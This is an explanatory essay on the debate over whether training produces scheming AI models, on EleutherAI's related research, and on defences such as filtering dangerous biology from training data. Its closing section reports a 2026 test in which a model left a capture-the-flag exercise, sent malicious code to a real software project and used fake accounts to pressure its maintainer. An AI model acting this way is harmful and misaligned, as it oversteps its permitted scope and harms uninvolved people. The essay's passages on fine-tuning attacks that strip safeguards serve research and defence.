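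He extended his example of Bob, who lives in a city with far more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones. Suppose the city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob spent an afternoon last week playing golf. Counting venues would have misled us about his afternoon, but we can infer little from that about where he ate on Saturday, and it doesn't justify confidence that he avoided the Chinese restaurants.

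The golf example would matter if the same bias explained both choices. Carlsmith therefore asked what property generalising networks have that schemers lack. If it is simplicity, the obvious candidate, the question is again whether schemers are simpler. Consistent behaviour on new inputs does not distinguish the two, because a schemer pursues the same hidden goal in training and afterwards. Belrose proposed networks' bias towards functions whose outputs change slowly, which the essay had already listed as evidence against scheming.

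Carlsmith also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, most of us would start by giving each resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even though nobody designed the town to be fair, as a die is. A partial answer is that people agree on how to count residents but not on how to count goals.

Carlsmith also complained that the essay left out two arguments about the path training takes. In one, a model picks up an unintended goal early, later realizes it is in training, and starts behaving well to protect that goal. In the other, training pushes a model towards the nearest goal that would earn high reward, and schemer goals are so common that one is likely to be close. He acknowledged that the variety of possible goals plays some part in both arguments, but neither relies only on counting goals.

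### Wentworth's argument from compression

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed that Belrose and Pope had refuted a common version of the counting argument, which he called "kinda-mediocre". He thought a better version would start from compression. Saying that a chess program searches for winning moves is a much shorter description than listing its move in every position. If networks generalise because training finds compact solutions, training might also find general-purpose search, which can take any goal and look for ways to achieve it. A network that learned this kind of search would have the goal slot that Belrose and Pope had argued against.

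Belrose found this idea of search too vague and asked for a rigorous definition. She also suspected that a network could search internally without seeking power, and that such search would almost always be harmless. Wentworth conceded that nobody understood general-purpose search well enough to define it, or networks' biases well enough to formalize the compression argument. He did not think this made the underlying idea wrong, since every science began with concepts that nobody could yet define.

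The chess example also shows a limit to the argument. A program that only plays chess can be shorter if winning at chess is built into its search than if the search has to accept any goal. Compression favours general-purpose search only when the tasks are varied enough that using it makes the whole program shorter.

### Byrnes on counting and simplicity

A reviewer who returned to the critique after the release of GPT-5 praised its main point and asked what a correct counting argument about goals would look like. Byrnes answered that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". In his example, there are many sentences like "The goal is aardvark" and "The goal is abacus", but only one "The goal is helpfulness". The simplicity version of the argument is that the specification "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". If the specification stops after "is", whatever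 happens to be in the computer's memory supplies the goal.

Suppose that in the 20-weight network, 7 weights make the model a capable planner, 3 more determine which of 8 possible goals it has, and the other 10 do nothing. If only one of the goals is the intended one, 1,024 settings give an honest model and 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 give a schemer, so counting goals gives odds of 7 to 1 in favor of a schemer. Measuring simplicity gives the same answer, since 7 weights must be fixed to get a planner with any of the 8 goals and 10 must be fixed to get one with the intended goal.

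The reviewer had suggested that deception is more complicated than honesty. If working out when to deceive required fixing 3 more weights, only 7 × 128 = 896 settings would give a schemer, and honest models would slightly outnumber schemers. Byrnes agreed that counting alone makes long-term planning and effective deception unlikely, and that an untrained network can do neither. But people who worry about powerful AI are asking about systems that can already do both. An honest system of that kind needs the same 3 weights fixed, so schemers again outnumber honest models 7 to 1. Byrnes accepted that a schemer still has to do extra computation to keep its story separate from the truth, though he thought this might be only very slight evidence against scheming.

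Greenblatt had pointed out a different problem with this kind of calculation in 2024. A model could earn high reward without scheming if it had one of several goals besides the intended one, such as wanting the reward itself. If 3 of the 8 goals, including the intended one, don't lead to scheming, the odds of scheming fall to 5 to 3. Hubinger agreed that he had left these other goals out to keep the argument simple.

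Byrnes's argument also requires that a model's goal be separate from its abilities and that training leave the goal to chance. The second condition is plausible once a model is already a schemer. If it would behave perfectly in training whatever its goal was, changing the goal would not change its score, so the gradient on the goal's weights would be zero. The condition is much less plausible earlier, before the model can plan well enough to scheme. At that stage different goals would lead to different behaviour, and training would favour some of them. The order in which a model acquires its goals and abilities could therefore matter more than the number of possible goals.

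### Turner's parallel critique

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner made a case similar to Belrose and Pope's but explained the mistake differently. Turner, like Hubinger, thought the mistake was to count functions rather than measure the volume of weights that produce each one. Turner cited some evidence that this volume is a good guide to how often training finds a function. But nobody knew the volumes for schemers and honest models, and Hubinger agreed that people did not understand the space of weights well enough to work them out.

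Symmetry is one reason the volumes are hard to calculate. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves a network's function unchanged, so a layer of 100 distinct units has 100! equivalent orderings, or about 10¹⁵⁸. Turner therefore doubted that statements like "there is only one honest model" had ever been about weights.

Turner wrote that the probability of scheming falls substantially without the counting argument. Developers could then learn more from testing and correcting models, and would not need interpretability tools that work in the worst case. Turner also asked how much interpretability research was officially meant to catch deceptive models. EleutherAI gave this as one reason for its work on truth probes, but not for the tuned lens or LEACE.

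Turner's claim is narrower than Belrose and Pope's. It covers models that developers train on text and then lightly adjust using human feedback, but not models they deliberately train to be autonomous agents.

### What counting adds to a prior

The reviewer who had questioned the argument about goals also asked what counting adds once someone has chosen a prior. If simpler goals are more probable, the number of complicated ones may not matter. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be about 95% confident that the true value lies between 0.57 and 0.63.

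A defender of counting arguments replied that one just multiplies the number of possibilities by their probabilities, and that on any reasonable prior most of the total goes to goals people would not want. The method is correct, but the claim about reasonable priors is the one in dispute, and the defender did not calculate the total for any particular prior.

The reviewer's main evidence was an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin in random places in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. A huge number of strange rules would fit those levels and still fail elsewhere, but the agent learned the intended one.

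This is good evidence that a small amount of the right data can rule out a wrong goal, at least when the goal shows in the agent's behaviour. It is weak evidence about schemers, because an AI that wanted something else and understood that it was in training would collect the coin wherever it was, so varying the levels would not expose it. Byrnes said that such scheming was far beyond the coin-collecting agents, and he was unsure how well the idea fitted current language models.

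### The debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The reviewer had been thinking of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Its website explains that an AI may not want what its developers trained it to want because there are many ways to do well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that friendly behaviour is poor evidence of an AI's aims, since many goals could lead it to play a friendly role and most of them would turn out badly.

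Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answered with a parody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. One could say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody would take the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence. (Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.)

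The parody shows that counting motives is a bad way to judge a coworker. We are confident that the cookies are safe because we know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners. A competent schemer would be as friendly as an honest AI, so friendliness alone can't give us the same confidence about AI. Barnett and colleagues therefore also need a reason to think that schemers are rare to begin with.

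They offer one by comparing training with upbringing. If a person grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, we can predict that they will probably think so too. They think gradient descent is closer to this kind of learning than to evolution, for much the same reason that Pope had given Soares. They also point out that the failures listed in the book's online appendix, such as blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, are recognisably human. This is a fair reply to the claim that AIs will have alien drives, but it is less reassuring about scheming, because people scheme too, as Barnett had told Belrose in 2024.

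Another exchange concerned an allegory in which people can see only the part of a shape that their training data determines, while the AI may have any larger shape that includes that part. The reviewer objected that the allegory treated all these shapes as equally likely, when networks tend to learn simple ones. A defender answered that several simple shapes might also fit, and that nobody knows which data would single out the right one. The reviewer agreed that alignment is hard, but thought this was a different reason. If the problem is choosing the data, developers can study how particular data affect a model, as in the coin experiment.

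### Two essays from 2026

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compared the case for inevitable doom to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that a working protein has perhaps one chance in 10⁷⁷ of forming at random, and conclude that evolution could not have found it. But evolution modifies existing proteins rather than drawing each one at random. The proteins that let people see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so it is fairly easy to get one by modifying the other. Gyges thinks Yudkowsky makes the same mistake by stressing the 2^1,000,000 possible minds a million bits wide. Developers start from human data and existing models, and can reach only a tiny part of that space.

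Searching step by step can be much faster than guessing. Guessing a particular 100-bit string takes about 10³⁰ attempts on average, but someone who can test each bit separately needs at most 100 tests. But such a search finds whatever passes the tests. Natural selection finds proteins that work because organisms with broken ones tend to die. If trainers reward answers that only look good, an equally efficient search will find a model that produces them. Gyges gives a strong reason to reject "vanishingly unlikely" but less reason to expect the search to find what developers want.

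A footnote in the essay comes close to Hubinger's position. The No Free Lunch theorems say that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Gyges notes that mathematicians have proved this no longer holds when problems are weighted by the universal prior, which favors simpler ones. Hubinger had used the same prior to defend a counting argument. He and Gyges agree that simple possibilities should count for more but disagree about what this implies for AI.

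Gyges also uses Belrose's comparison between AIs and people. Yudkowsky would prefer humanity to stop building advanced AI and enhance human intelligence first. Gyges replies that developers have white-box access to an AI and can read its internal state, which nobody can do with a genetically enhanced person.

The other essay, from May 2026, warned that a count of goals can mislead in the way a flat map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. Its author gave the example of DNA in the comments. Most DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would probably not give it legs, but evolution produces clever animals with legs quite reliably. Someone who only counted the sequences would wrongly expect clever animals to lack legs. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that makes AIs reliably leave people alone.

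A commenter replied that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space one could choose, unless one builds human values into the choice. But the commenter thought the main task was to find out how training changes the odds. Using made-up numbers as an illustration, the commenter put the chance of a friendly superintelligence at almost zero for random weights, about 20% after training on text, and perhaps 50% after further training. The example shows that a person can defend counting and still think that nearly all the useful evidence comes from elsewhere.

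### Concessions

Hubinger said in 2024 that counting functions does not work. He did not claim to have an airtight argument that networks are likely to become deceptive, and he thought deception was unlikely in models trained only to predict text. His main worry was about later training that rewards AIs for achieving goals. Greenblatt doubted that any counting argument was solid, but he found the intuition behind such arguments somewhat reasonable and put the chance of spontaneous scheming at about 25%. Byrnes accepted that counting gives negligible evidence for doom if there are other reasons to think AIs will not understand their situation and scheme.

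Turner said it was wrong to call counting arguments "no evidence", since in isolation they are a tiny amount of evidence for scheming. But Turner would have expected people to find better arguments if scheming were a real danger, so on balance treated the weakness of these as extremely slight evidence against it. Turner also accepted that training an AI hard on outcomes might well produce lasting, goal-directed reasoning. Barnett likewise thought the title of Belrose and Pope's essay went too far, and that 0.1% was too confident. He found it more plausible that training might accidentally reward scheming, a concern that does not involve counting. Belrose replied that "no evidence" was a fair way to describe a negligible amount, and that she did not need to answer the other worry until someone made it concrete. The reviewer, who had grudgingly given the critique 9 points, cut this to 1 after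 reading Byrnes's explanation.

Belrose and Hubinger ended up agreeing more about method than about the probability of scheming. Belrose said that "lots of ways" to be a schemer should mean that schemers have a large share of the probability over networks, and that whether they do is an empirical question. Hubinger also expected more from experiments than from theory. Belrose's team later developed a way to estimate the volume of weights around a trained network.

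## How far the optimism shaped EleutherAI's research, 2023 to 2026

Belrose's low estimate of the likelihood of scheming depends on what kind of network training tends to produce, so it was natural for her team to measure the volume of weights after the exchange with Hubinger. In February 2024, the month of that exchange, she and Pope also published a study of what networks learn first. These two projects are the closest EleutherAI came to testing the optimists' claims. Much of the lab's other work began before anyone wrote those claims down, or came from people who had no part in making them.

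### Dates and stated reasons

When Belrose published the white-box argument in September 2023, her team had already released the tuned lens and LEACE. The lab's interest in how models change during training was older still. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) described a suite of 16 models, all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each. They first used it to study memorisation, the effect of a term's frequency in the training text, and ways to reduce gender bias.

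The published essays therefore can't have led anyone at the lab to these methods, and a pessimist could share the reasons given in the lens and LEACE papers.

The research may also have shaped the optimism. Someone who has just used a formula to delete a concept from a model's activations could reasonably start to think of models as controllable. Belrose's interviews suggest that she had connected the two subjects by 2024. In *Inside the Mind of AI*, recorded with Robert Wright that January, she discussed her low score on an "AI doomer test", how to teach and unteach concepts, and how to change an AI's mind. In November, an episode of *Machine Learning Street Talk* covered LEACE, the order in which networks learn, and her objections to the usual story of AI doom. According to the episode's description, the learning order could have important implications for AI safety. This makes her research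 at least partly a reason for optimism, but it doesn't establish whether optimism ever motivated the research.

### The grant

Funding is a better-documented influence. In November 2023, the month "AI is easy to control" was published, Open Philanthropy recommended a four-year grant of $2,642,273 to EleutherAI (about $660,000 a year) for Belrose to do interpretability research and hire people to help. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI.

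The programme existed because AI might be dangerous, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have been funding a particular view of how dangerous. It employed Carlsmith, who published his 25% estimate for scheming that same month, and it had just given Pope first prize in its essay contest.

Biderman and Belrose had told the funder about the tuned lens, the quirky models and a project on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into features that may be easier to interpret. The conversation took about an hour, half spent clarifying the research agenda and half discussing what to do next. Biderman remembered it as very easy because the two organisations turned out to share interests. In this account, the lab won the grant with methods it already had, and the question of whether AI is easy to control did not come up.

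The grant, which came from a programme on AI risk, then paid for the two studies that bear most directly on whether the optimists are right. According to the papers, Open Philanthropy funded the 2024 study of what networks learn first, and an Open Philanthropy grant supported both researchers on the 2025 study of volume.

### What networks learn first

The idea behind the 2024 study came from outside the lab. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that networks use the simplest statistics of their data first and more complicated ones later. They trained networks on artificial datasets that imitated real data more and more closely. Belrose and colleagues instead trained networks on real data and tested them on artificial data during training.

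For images, the simplest statistics are the average values of each pixel. Next come covariances, which record whether two pixels tend to be bright together, and then patterns among three or more pixels. A standard expansion shows why the simple ones might matter first. If a loss L depends on one number x with average μ, then

average loss = L(μ) + ½ L″(μ) × variance + ⅙ L‴(μ) × average of (x − μ)³ + …

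The fractions shrink quickly, from ½ to ⅙ to 1/24. Early in training, before anything has made the later terms large, the average and the variance should account for most of the loss. Training can then make the later terms matter, probably in order. The team offered this argument as motivation for the experiments and did not claim to have proved it.

They tested two predictions about a network that relies only on simple statistics. The network should label pictures of dogs as goldfish if the pictures are edited to have the simple statistics of goldfish pictures. It should also do as well as before on pictures stripped of everything except their simple statistics.

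For the first test, the team edited images using optimal transport, which finds the smallest change that gives one set of data the statistics of another. For a single pixel, the edit that matches the average and the spread is

new value = μ_B + (σ_B ÷ σ_A) × (old value − μ_A)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation in the original class A and the target class B. Suppose a pixel averages 0.4 in dog pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.7 in goldfish pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A dog picture with 0.5 at that pixel gets 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.9. For whole images, covariance matrices take the place of the standard deviations, so that pairs of pixels match too.

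On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network unaffected by the edit would almost never choose the target class, and one guessing at random would choose it 10% of the time. After 1,024 training steps, networks of one modern design, ConvNeXt, chose it for more than 40% of the edited images. The effect of the cruder edit, which matched each pixel separately, had peaked earlier in training.

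For the second test, the team generated images that matched the simple statistics of real images but were otherwise as random as possible. To a person, the artificial CIFAR-10 pictures look nothing like aeroplanes or cats. Early in training, though, some networks classified images with independently drawn pixels more accurately than real photographs. Accuracy on these images peaked sooner, and at a lower level, than accuracy on images that also matched the real covariances. By the end of training, at 65,536 steps, accuracy on the artificial images had often dropped below chance.

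The pattern held for several network designs, and network size made little difference. It was weaker on some datasets. With photographs of house numbers, no network beat chance on images that matched only single-pixel statistics, perhaps because the digits come in so many colours and fonts. With handwritten digits, networks lost little accuracy late in training, because averages and covariances are enough to draw a recognisable digit.

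The team extended the idea to text by proving that word frequencies play the same role as pixel statistics. For example, one number can be 1 if the first word of a text is "apple" and 0 if it isn't, and a second number can be 1 if the third word is "pear" and 0 if it isn't. The average of their product is the probability that both words appear in those places, so pair frequencies are second-order statistics, like covariances.

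During training, the Pythia models' loss fell twice on artificial text that matched real text only in its single-token or token-pair frequencies. The first fall ended between steps 64 and 256, and the second began at about step 1,024. Later checkpoints of the largest model predicted the end of each artificial text better than its beginning, as if they were estimating the frequencies from the text so far, which is evidence that the second fall came from a different skill. This improvement within a text appeared by about step 1,000 for single-token text and after step 8,000 for token-pair text.

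### What the learning order implies for scheming

The paper's results give Belrose and Pope some support, though it does not discuss scheming. A schemer has to act on combinations of circumstances, such as being unobserved and having a real chance to succeed. Rules about combinations depend on more complicated statistics than rules about single cues, so a network would probably learn them later. That fits Pope's claim that an AI will pick up human values before it becomes capable of anything catastrophic.

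The same results also illustrate something the pessimists fear. A network that classifies a dog as a goldfish because of its colours has learned a stand-in for the category its trainers meant. One of Carlsmith's arguments starts with a model that similarly picks up an unintended goal early and later becomes capable enough to protect it. In the experiment, training got rid of the stand-in because it produced wrong answers on real photographs, whereas a schemer's goal would keep producing right answers. To test that case, researchers would need a stand-in that never makes the network's answers worse during training, and these networks had none.

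The optimists' views more plausibly influenced this paper than any other from the lab. Both of them worked on it, and it came out in the same month as their essay on counting arguments, which relied on claims about inductive bias. But the team gave a scientific reason for the work, which was to understand how networks generalise in the hope of making them more robust and predictable. Four of the six researchers also had no part in the essays.

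### How to measure local volume

Belrose had told Hubinger that the share of probability belonging to schemers was an empirical question. Eleven months later, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) described a way to measure a small part of it. The method takes one trained network, called the anchor, and estimates the probability that randomly initialized weights would land in the region around it where networks behave almost identically to the anchor.

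"Almost identically" means that the average KL divergence between the two networks' outputs stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Pick a random direction in the space of weights.
2. Move away from the anchor in that direction until the behaviour differs by more than the cutoff, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions and combine the results.

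If every setting of the weights were equally likely, the volume would be proportional to the average of rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. But some weights, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every test picture, don't affect the network's output on the test inputs. These weights can change without limit, which makes the volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by the bell curve from which developers draw the initial weights, which always gives a finite probability.

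They estimated the probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a small language model. That is about as likely as correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

### Why rare directions matter

An ellipse shows why this measurement is difficult. Suppose it is 200 units long and 2 units wide, so its area is π × 100 × 1, or about 314. One can estimate the area by measuring the distance r from the centre to the edge in random directions and averaging πr². In the typical direction, at 45 degrees to the long axis, r is about 1.4 and πr² is about 6, which is 50 times too small. Directions within 0.6 degrees of the long axis account for half of the area, but only about 0.6% of random directions fall there, so a handful of measurements will probably miss them all.

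The problem gets much worse with millions of weights, because the calculation uses rⁿ instead of r², where r is the distance and n is the number of weights. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction that extends 1% further counts for about 10^14,700 times as much in the uniform version of the calculation. The largest single measurement then accounts for almost all of the average, and more sampling barely helps.

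Scherlis and Belrose dealt with this by sampling long directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They found these directions using the running average of each weight's squared gradient that Adam, a popular optimiser, already keeps during training. A weight whose gradients have been small can usually move further before the behaviour changes. Sampling this way raised the estimates substantially. A higher estimate is almost certainly better here, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m.

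On a network with only 4,810 weights, they could calculate the exact curvature of the behaviour in every direction, which ought to show where the region is longest. They were puzzled that using this curvature hardly helped, while cruder approximations worked much better. They also said it was unclear how close even their best estimates were to the truth.

### Memorisers have less room

The main experiment compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. The researchers trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding Goldstein and colleagues' loss term, which rewards bad answers on a separate set of images. Both networks did well on the ordinary training images, and the poisoned one had the smaller local volume.

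This was true even when the researchers measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two networks could not be told apart by their answers. The measurement detected poor generalisation even though the network made no mistakes on those images. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume because the extra term held back its learning. Its volume dropped below the other network's at around step 30,000, when it began to overfit.

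Scherlis and Belrose took this as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, the idea that training tends to find solutions that occupy a lot of weight space and that simple solutions occupy more of it. For two regions A and B where the training loss is equally low,

odds of ending in A = (volume of A ÷ volume of B) × (density in A ÷ density in B)

where density means how likely training is to end at a typical point in the region, relative to drawing that point at random before training. If the densities are about equal, the volumes decide. The study measured local volumes for particular networks but not densities, so it did not test the hypothesis directly.

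It is the only project for which there is direct evidence that the team was thinking about scheming. The paper ends with the hope that such estimates can help to detect "backdoors, scheming, or other unwanted hidden behavior in models". When announcing it, Belrose said that networks should be aligned instinctively, without working out whether good behaviour serves an ulterior motive. Belrose also linked to Carlsmith's report and suggested that a complexity measure might reveal the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do.

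The documented influence here is worry about scheming more than optimism about control. Someone who puts the probability of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% has little need for a detector, except to convince others or to catch models trained to scheme. Belrose also had a smaller role in the research than Scherlis, who came up with the main ideas, wrote the code and ran all the experiments. Belrose suggested using KL divergence, noticed the link to description length and proposed the framing about random sampling.

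The result gives weak support to the view that schemers are rare. If scheming takes extra machinery, as overfitting seems to, the region around a schemer should be smaller than the region around an honest model that does the same job. But nobody had a schemer to measure, and a schemer need not generalise badly. Many small regions could also take up more space in total than one big region, as in the dispute over counting. And identifying which of two networks like Pythia 31M is even ten times as probable as the other would require an estimate of the exponent accurate to about one part in 360 million.

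### The lab drops local volume

EleutherAI tried the method on both of the uses its inventors had in mind, and neither worked.

The first was to predict how networks learn. Teney and colleagues had reported that networks with more layers and larger initial weights compute more complicated functions, so these networks should have less local volume. EleutherAI measured local volume in untrained networks with one to five extra layers, five kinds of hidden unit and a tenfold range of weight sizes, using 100 random starts for each combination, and did not find the expected pattern.

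The lab then trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Volume generally shrank with training, as before. But networks with two common kinds of hidden unit, ReLU and GELU, had similar volumes, even though the GELU networks were more likely to "grok", or suddenly start generalising long after fitting the training examples. A network's final volume was therefore a poor guide to how it had learned. EleutherAI concluded that no single number was likely to capture a network's inductive bias. The most direct attempt to measure the volumes at issue in the counting debate hasn't yet produced anything either side could use.

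The second use was to detect misaligned models. EleutherAI tested this on POSER, a set of models that includes some deliberately trained to be misaligned. The lab had thought that small random changes to the weights might disturb a strategising model more than an honest one. Other researchers had already found that random changes to the activations had this effect, and EleutherAI reproduced their result. When it changed the weights instead, the misaligned models' behaviour shifted slightly less than the aligned models' did. The size of the shift was a mediocre detector, whether a larger or a smaller shift was taken as the sign of misalignment. Restricting the changes to the layer used in the activation test made no difference.

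Local volume also did badly at spotting anomalous outputs, the task on which the lab had tested its quirky models. Flagging inputs with unusually small volume gave an average AUROC of 0.38, worse than guessing. A second scoring method reached 0.57, while a detector based on ordinary activations reached 0.76. EleutherAI said it did not plan to pursue the research further.

In its explanation, the lab described a model's parameters as "inherently meaningless and uninterpretable" because they are a complicated compression of everything in the training data, whereas people can read the training data itself. This is consistent with Belrose and Pope's white-box argument that gradient descent can use the weights even if nobody understands them. But it reduces what developers can expect to learn by looking at the weights themselves, although the team's activation-based methods still worked better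 than chance.

### From weights to training data

After dropping local volume, the lab turned to data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the examples that produced it. The simplest version uses the same gradients as training. If the model takes one small step on a training example, its loss on some other question changes by approximately

change in loss = −step size × (gradient for the example · gradient for the question)

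where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Take a network with two weights and a step size of 0.01. If the gradients are (2, −1) for the example and (3, 1) for the question, the product is 5 and the loss on the question falls by about 0.05. Another example, with a gradient of (−1, 2), gives −1, so training on it makes the answer slightly worse. Researchers who calculate this for every training example can look for the ones that pushed the model towards an unwanted answer.

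Doing it for a language model requires computing and storing an enormous number of gradients. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), whose nine authors include Belrose and Biderman, introduced a free library for this purpose. The library includes the first open-source versions of three leading attribution methods. Its suggested uses are debugging undesirable behaviour and choosing better training data.

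Data attribution suits the view that training is where developers get most of their control. It also addresses a gap in the white-box argument, which covers how developers can change a model but not how they find out what in its training needs changing. EleutherAI's project on training dynamics, *Interpreting Across Time*, has a similar purpose. Its main goal is to understand how behaviour develops during training and what trainers can do to "deliberately induce or suppress undesirable behaviors". Belrose's optimism could plausibly have encouraged this work. But the lab said it turned to data because an earlier method had failed, and the Pythia checkpoints had led its researchers to study training dynamics before the optimists published anything.

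In late 2026, Belrose still leads the interpretability team. According to EleutherAI, the team works on interpretability methods, training dynamics, data attribution, open-weight safety and behavioural safety. The behavioural safety research looks at when a model's answer reflects what it knows and when it reflects what the model learned in training was safe or would be rewarded. This is close to the problem that led the team to build truth probes, and a lab would probably drop it if everyone there thought alignment was solved.

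### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

The lab's most practical result about control came from its work on open-weight safety. Anyone can train away an open model's safeguards, so *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. The study was a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

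The researchers chose to filter out knowledge related to biological weapons. They first searched each document for about 6,000 terms associated with the topic. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went directly into the training data. A small classifier then identified which of the rest were really about dangerous biology. The classifier required less than 1% as much computation as training.

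They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The final phase, covering the last 50 billion tokens, used more specialised text. A strong filter dropped every flagged document without using the classifier, removing 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the final phase. A weaker filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 5.0%.

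The standard test of the models' knowledge has four choices per question, so random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore used 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone, and a second version with 1,076 questions that did not show the model the choices side by side. The filtered models scored close to chance on the second version and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's own summary of the work, reports that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on a broad test of general knowledge and that the lab prefers the weaker one.

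The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific papers the questions came from. This took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models learned some of the material but still knew less than the unfiltered model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes filtering as over ten times more effective against such attacks than defences added after training.

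The main rival was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous text. Much like LEACE, it is meant to erase all the information that the activations encode linearly, but it uses training instead of a formula. The table compares the two defences.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Model learns some, but stays below the unfiltered model | Knowledge soon returns |
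| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | No change | Knowledge soon returns |
| Putting the relevant passage in the prompt | Model uses it almost as well as the unfiltered model | Model mostly fails to use it |
| Fine-tuning, then adding the passage | Defence fails | Defence fails |

Combining the two defences gave better protection against several attacks, but not against the last one in the table. The team also tried adding false biology to the final phase of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This did not clearly help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

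### Whether filtering fits the optimism

Pope had listed control over all of an AI's training data among the developer's advantages, and *Deep Ignorance* demonstrates this well. It filters one subject out of a model's training data and compares the result with the same model trained without the filter, which no parent could do with a child.

But EleutherAI also concedes in the study that editing a finished model is not enough once other people can edit it. Fine-tuning is white-box optimisation, and it works as well for an attacker as for the developer. EleutherAI argues that safeguards designed for models behind a company's interface are trivial to remove from open-weight models, so developers should start by removing dangerous material from the training data. A company that keeps its weights secret does not face this attack, and Belrose and Pope's argument about hidden aims concerns what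 the model itself might do rather than what an attacker might do with it.

The Wikipedia result is harder for them to dismiss, because it involves no dangerous data and doesn't require an attacker. Ordinary further training brought back knowledge that circuit breaking appeared to have erased, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them in place. Belrose and Pope had expected training to take apart the circuitry behind an unwanted plan and reuse it. Their prediction was about plans rather than knowledge of biology, and short fine-tuning is much weaker than full training, but in this case the unwanted circuitry seems to have stayed in place.

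Any match between the study and the optimists' views is probably a coincidence. Belrose is not an author, and the lab's post only thanks her, among many others, for helpful discussions. EleutherAI's long commitment to publishing weights explains the project well enough, since a lab that releases models to everyone needs safeguards that still work after release.

Filtering also requires developers to know which documents teach what they want to prevent. It worked for specialised biology, which is concentrated in a small share of the training text, but the lab says it does not seem to work for toxicity. The skills a scheming model would need, such as planning and predicting what people will notice, appear in novels, history books and ordinary conversation, and a model that had never read about them would not be very useful.

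## What later models showed about training and hidden aims, 2024 to 2026

When Belrose and Pope wrote their essays, people mostly used language models to answer one message at a time. By 2026 they were giving models long tasks with tools and little supervision, which gave the models many more chances to do things their developers did not want. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) documented one such case in unusual detail after testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in July 2026. The case and related research bear on three of the optimists' claims: that training removes hidden bad behaviour, that scheming will not arise by itself, and that access to a model's internals gives people practical control.

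### The July 2026 incident

The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was standard for its cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's safeguards for its general-release models were off.

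UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, taking 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, after failing to get into the network by the permitted routes, Mythos 5 turned to a software project run by people unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the maintainer rejected the code and the run eventually timed out. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking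 as "personas" and treated them as simulated parts of the exercise.

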